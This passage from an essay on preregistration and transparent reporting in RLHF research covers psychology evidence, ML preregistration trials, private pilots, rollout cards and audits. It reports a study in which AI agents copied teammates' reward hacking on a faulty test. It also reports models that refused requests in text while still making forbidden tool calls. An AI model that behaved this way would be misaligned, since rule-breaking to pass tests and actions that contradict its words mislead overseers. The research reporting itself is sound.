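With a standard deviation of 2 points, eight seeds per method give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With the standard deviation of 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured in their Greek experiments, the chance would be about 25%. The pilot history also shows readers that this team had tried 11 GRPO settings and only one DPO setting, so its search ranges may suit GRPO better.

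### Does preregistration change what researchers publish?

Most of the evidence on preregistration comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports, a format in which journals review the plan and accept the paper before anyone knows the results. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect, measured as a correlation, of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others.

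Vaccaro cites these two studies and a third as early evidence that preregistration works, but the third found no clear difference in positive results or effect sizes. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) paired 193 preregistered studies with studies on similar topics from the same year. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. The average effect size was 0.29 with preregistration and 0.36 without, but the difference was not significant. Preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and more often used a power calculation to choose their sample size.

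The studies' designs partly explain the disagreement. Van den Akker and colleagues left out Registered Reports, in which journals can't reject a paper for a negative result. They also followed up the registered hypotheses in preregistered studies but counted nearly every statistical test in ordinary papers. Ordinary papers contain many minor tests, and including those probably lowered their share of positive results.

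Many plans also constrain researchers very little. Maziarz cites findings that about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report every planned hypothesis, and that only one of 27 studies disclosed all its deviations. In economics, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that registration alone reduced selective analysis in randomized trials, but it did find signs of a reduction when researchers also filed a detailed analysis plan. This suggests that registering "we will compare GRPO with DPO on helpfulness" would achieve little for an RLHF study.

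Parapsychology is a useful comparison because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report significant results in 16% of preregistered studies and 46.6% of those that weren't preregistered. If there are no real effects, about 5% should be significant, so the preregistered studies still exceeded the expected rate, but by much less.

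Preregistration was not randomly assigned in any of these comparisons, so differences between the researchers may explain part of the gaps. I think the evidence supports detailed plans, especially when they are reviewed before the results are known, but we can't estimate from it how much such plans would shrink a typical RLHF gain.

### Trials in machine learning and AI safety

Researchers in machine learning have tried preregistration several times. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, drafted questions for studies of language technology and argued for Registered Reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people use "preregistration" for both reviewer-approved plans and plans that nobody has reviewed.

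NeurIPS hosted workshops on reviewed preregistration in 2020 and 2021. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, explains that researchers submitted papers without results and ran the experiments after acceptance. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 of these papers, on topics such as object detection and video generation. None concerns RLHF, which few teams used on language models at the time.

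Hofman and colleagues tried their two-part plan with six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had trouble committing to details such as how to fill in missing values. When asked afterward what they would do if test accuracy were lower than expected, three described steps that would have reused the test data, such as shrinking the model or trying other settings and testing again. They had filled in the form without learning why they should test only once. The sample is tiny, but RLHF teams face the same temptation because they compare many versions of a model on the same public benchmarks.

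*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

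Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol with the design, sample size, main outcome, analysis code and a predicted range for each result, so readers can see which results were surprising. Vaid dated and explained any changes, and the paper states that the pooled analysis was planned only after the experiments. It also reports null results. For example, all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules on their second problem.

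Readers can't yet check Vaid's protocols, which are stored in the project's own repository and will be released only with the published article. Dates in such repositories usually come from the researcher's own computer, so they are weaker evidence than an independent registry's timestamp. The experiments also used already trained models, so most conditions could include 84 agents or more, but few RLHF teams could afford 84 training runs per method.

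### Bugs and private pilots

Preregistration doesn't prevent bugs. A team that registers a DeepSpeed version with the gradient fault can follow its plan exactly and still train a weak baseline. Similarly, Li could have registered five seeds and obtained five identical runs.

A team can preregister some checks for implementation faults. Checking whether two seeds produce different data orders would have exposed Li's problem. Printing one complete input to the policy and one to the reward model would have revealed the missing stories in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment. Independent reruns remain the best protection against other faults. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announced an official, experimental track for such studies in 2026.

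Private pilot runs are harder to deal with. Suppose the team behind the invented method A in the previous section had run its 12 configurations privately and then registered only the one with the largest lead over DPO, 7.4 points. Rerunning it with new seeds would remove the luck from that figure. But because much of the variation between configurations was real, the lead would probably still be about 6 points, roughly twice the 3.1-point average across all 12. The registered experiment would look like a clean confirmation, and readers would learn nothing about the settings where A barely helped.

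Researchers can choose the favorable path before registering it, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking. Vaccaro proposes requiring researchers to disclose their pilot history, but admits that dishonest ones can lie. One of Hofman and colleagues' students suggested automatically recording what researchers do during data preparation and training. This would suit RLHF well, because computing clusters already log the jobs that people run. Attaching that log is easier than reconstructing months of experiments from memory, and researchers would have to leave a run out deliberately.

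### Exploration and forced changes

A team can explore for months without a plan and preregister only the final comparison, which takes only 16 training runs in the plan above. Many researchers would object that RLHF work is mostly exploratory, and it's true that no one could write a useful plan for trying ideas and changing them when they fail, but that work doesn't need to be registered. One of Hofman and colleagues' students worried that an earlier project on language-model architectures could never have been preregistered, then realized that it had been exploratory and didn't need to be. A team that can't do those runs can still publish its exploration and present its claims as exploratory.

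Vaccaro also answers the opposite objection, that experiments on AI models are too cheap to be worth registering. She argues that their low cost makes it easier to try many versions without disclosing them. Her argument applies to the evaluation half of an RLHF study.

The plan may also have to change during training. A run may crash, a provider may withdraw the judge, or someone may discover a library fault, and following the original plan could then make the study worse. The team should log the date of each change, the reason for it, and whether they had seen any relevant results. If possible, they should also report the result under the original plan. Replacing the judge after the new method has lost casts more doubt on the result than repairing a fault for both methods before comparing them.

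If a team has made too many changes for readers to follow, it can treat the work so far as a pilot, then freeze the code, draw new prompts, and retrain both methods with new seeds. This works only if the team set aside enough unused prompts at the start. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because the team has probably used them already.

Reviewing a study before its results are known offers stronger protection. Reviewers can question a weak baseline while it is still easy to improve, and they can't reject the paper because the new method did worse than the baseline. But someone has to find qualified reviewers and wait for them, and a review that takes several months is a serious problem in a field where the base model may be out of date by then. Early review makes most sense for claims that are influential or expensive to test, such as that a training method makes models safer. Teams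 worried about rivals copying their ideas can keep a registered plan private until they publish.

### Code, logs and rollout cards

Readers need the code, the configuration files and the full list of runs to interpret an RLHF result. Publishing the code lets others repeat the reported run but, as Vaccaro notes, doesn't show which other runs the researchers tried first. Configuration files add the settings that people forget to mention, such as whether the optimizer used offloading. The full list of runs shows how long the search was and how often training failed.

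No audit appears to have counted how many RLHF papers report their seeds and search ranges. The closest is an audit by Masters and colleagues of 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models. None of the repositories reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score, and most dropped such failures without a visible count. In that audit, a run is one attempt at a task, not a whole training run, but leaving out failed training runs in the same way would hide a collapsed model.

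Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with their results. It includes:

- a record of every attempt, with the task, the model's outputs and actions, the timing, and whether the attempt failed;
- the exact rule that turned those records into a score;
- a list of what that rule ignored or excluded.

With these records, others can rescore the same outputs without running the model again, as Masters and colleagues did for several public datasets. In one benchmark of data science competitions, the success rate was 34.2% if beating the median competitor counted as success and 13.3% if only a gold medal did. Neither figure is wrong, but a paper that reports one without stating the rule for success could easily mislead.

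In a safety test of models that use tools, Masters and colleagues found that 1,002 of the 4,855 responses whose text had been judged safe, about 21%, included a forbidden tool call, usually made while the model refused the request in writing. An RLHF study that scored only the text would have counted those responses as successes.

Rollout cards cover evaluation, so an RLHF team would need to add a table of training runs. The table would include abandoned runs and list each run's configuration, seed, software version, final scores and status. Even for a thousand runs, the file would be small. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that cards don't prevent selective reporting. A team could still publish a complete card for its best model and none for the others, so the table should be checked against a registered plan or the cluster's logs.

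### What companies could offer instead

Companies that train the most widely used models have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Rollout cards allow for this by letting a company publish redacted records, give access only to approved researchers, or release only summary information, as long as it states what is missing and why. For an RLHF result, the company could disclose the number of runs per method, the number that failed, the spread between seeds and the rule for choosing the final model without revealing the training data or the learning rate.

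A company could also register a plan without revealing it. It would compute a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document, and publish the code before training. Later it could show the plan to an auditor, who would recompute the hash to check that the plan had not changed. This fails if the company publishes hashes for twenty plans and shows the auditor only the one that worked. To prevent this, it would have to number its plans and show the auditor all of them.

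Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor could then compare the plans with the cluster's job logs and the saved model outputs. The auditor could publish a short statement, for example that the company trained 40 models with the new method and 6 with the baseline, and that 3 runs collapsed. With enough computing time, the auditor could also retrain the baseline using independent software to test for bugs that don't show up in the logs. Readers would still have to trust an auditor whom the company may have chosen and paid, so the statement should list any records the company withheld.
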